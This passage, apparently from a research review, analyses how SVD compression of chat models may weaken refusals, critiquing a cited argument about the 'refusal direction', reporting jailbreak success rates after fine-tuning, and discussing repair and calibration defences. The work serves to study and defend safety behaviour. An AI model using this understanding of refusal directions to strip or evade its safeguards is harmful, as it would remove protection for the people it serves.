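| 13B Chat | 38.3 | 90.1 | 84.1 |

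The rate rose in every case, to above 80% for both chat models. This agrees with the evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. But a model that labels everything "not wrong" would score 100% with or without a jailbreak, so attributing the change to the jailbreak instructions would require a comparison with the same models' rates on ordinary prompts.

Asante and colleagues did not run this test on the compressed models. If those models had also been fine-tuned on mathematics, the comparison with the plain 13B model would combine the effects of fine-tuning and compression.

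### The part of the refusal direction that truncation removes

Asante and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why SVD compression should weaken refusals. Let d be the refusal direction, with length 1, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the output directions of a weight matrix. One can write d as a combination of them:

$$d = \sum_k \lambda_k u_k, \qquad \lambda_k = d^{\top}u_k$$

After truncation to rank r, the matrix can output only combinations of the first r directions. The closest it can get to d is the sum of the first r terms, which leaves an error of

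$$\|d - \hat d\|^2 = \sum_{k>r}\lambda_k^2$$

Truncating further adds more squares to this sum. Squares are never negative, so the missing part of the refusal direction cannot shrink.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to any other direction in the model's activations, and it doesn't show that truncation removes a large part of the refusal direction. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has the main output direction (1, 3) divided by √10. Truncating this matrix to rank 1 would remove 10% of the refusal direction's squared length if that direction were (0, 1), but 90% if it were (1, 0).

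If the refusal direction had no particular relation to a matrix's output directions, the expected share of its squared length lost would equal the share of components discarded. Cutting a square matrix's parameters by 20% through factorisation means discarding 60% of its components, so the refusal direction would lose about 60% of its squared length. Anyone with an open chat model could measure the actual coefficients, but the paper does not report them.

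Even a large missing part need not weaken refusals. What matters is how much of the refusal signal the matrix loses on harmful prompts. For an input x, that loss is

$$d^{\top}(W - W_r)\,x = \sum_{k>r}\sigma_k\,\lambda_k\,(v_k^{\top}x)$$

where the σ's are the singular values and the v's the input directions. Each coefficient now comes with a singular value, and plain truncation discards the smallest of these. It also comes with the strength of the input in the matching direction, which depends on the prompt.

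If the refusal direction in the same example is (1, 0), truncation removes 90% of it. For the input (1, 1), the original and truncated matrices both output (3, 9), so the refusal signal, which is the first coordinate, stays at 3. For the input (1, −1), the original outputs (3, −1) and the truncated matrix outputs (0, 0), so the signal falls from 3 to 0. The same truncation can therefore preserve the refusal of one request and remove the refusal of another.

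The argument also treats each matrix separately, although many layers can add to the refusal direction. If truncation stops one matrix from writing part of that direction, another may still write it, but errors can also add up across layers. The net effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect in one matrix.

A repair method that Chhabra and Khalili designed for pruned models might suit factorised models well. It strengthens a layer's output along the original model's refusal direction:

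$$W' \;\longrightarrow\; (I + \alpha\,dd^{\top})\,W'$$

On their pruned models, this reduced attack success rates by up to 41% with almost no change in general accuracy. The rates were already low, so a 41% reduction could mean going from 17 successful attacks in 100 to 10. One drawback is that the method fills in some of the zeros that pruning created. If W' is a product of two thin factors, the multiplication merges into the left-hand factor and takes up no extra space. But the method can only amplify what is left, so if truncation has removed the whole refusal direction from a matrix's output, the added term is zero. Chhabra and Khalili did not try the method on factorised models.

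### Calibration on refusals

Wanda's results suggest that calibrating on harmful requests and refusals could help models keep their safety behaviour under SVD compression. Like ASVD, Wanda uses calibration text to see which weights multiply large inputs. Calibrating on this text instead of Alpaca lowered the success rate of attacks that add a string to the request from 24% to 13% on Llama-2 and from 13% to 4% on Llama-3. Average accuracy on five tests of general ability was only 1.7 points lower on Llama-2 and 0.3 points lower on Llama-3. The calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, however, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of request.

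von Rad and colleagues found a similar effect for mathematics. Calibrating on reasoning problems instead of web text raised a pruned Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 37% to 55%. Quantised models did not benefit significantly, so the choice of text matters more for some methods than for others.

The choice of calibration text should matter for whitening, because whitening depends directly on the calibration inputs. Take W = diag(3, 2) again, and suppose the first output carries the refusal signal. With the ordinary inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3), the whitened singular values are 3 and 6, so truncation to rank 1 discards the refusal signal. Adding a harmful request with the input (3, 0) changes the values to about 9.5 and 6. Truncation then keeps the refusal signal, but the matrix outputs zero for the ordinary input (0, 3). At a fixed rank, protecting refusals can use up capacity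 that other abilities need, so a developer would have to choose how much of the calibration text to devote to refusals.

Testing this would take fairly little compute. SVD-LLM can compress a 7-billion-weight model in minutes, so one could compress the same chat model twice, with and without refusals in the calibration text, and skip retraining. The test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, to catch a model that refuses everything, and should check that the answers are coherent. Asante and colleagues did not test a compressed chat model, and Hong, von Rad, Kadadekar, Chhabra and Khalili, and Li and their colleagues studied other compression methods, so none of their experiments measures how often a chat model still refuses harmful requests after SVD compression.
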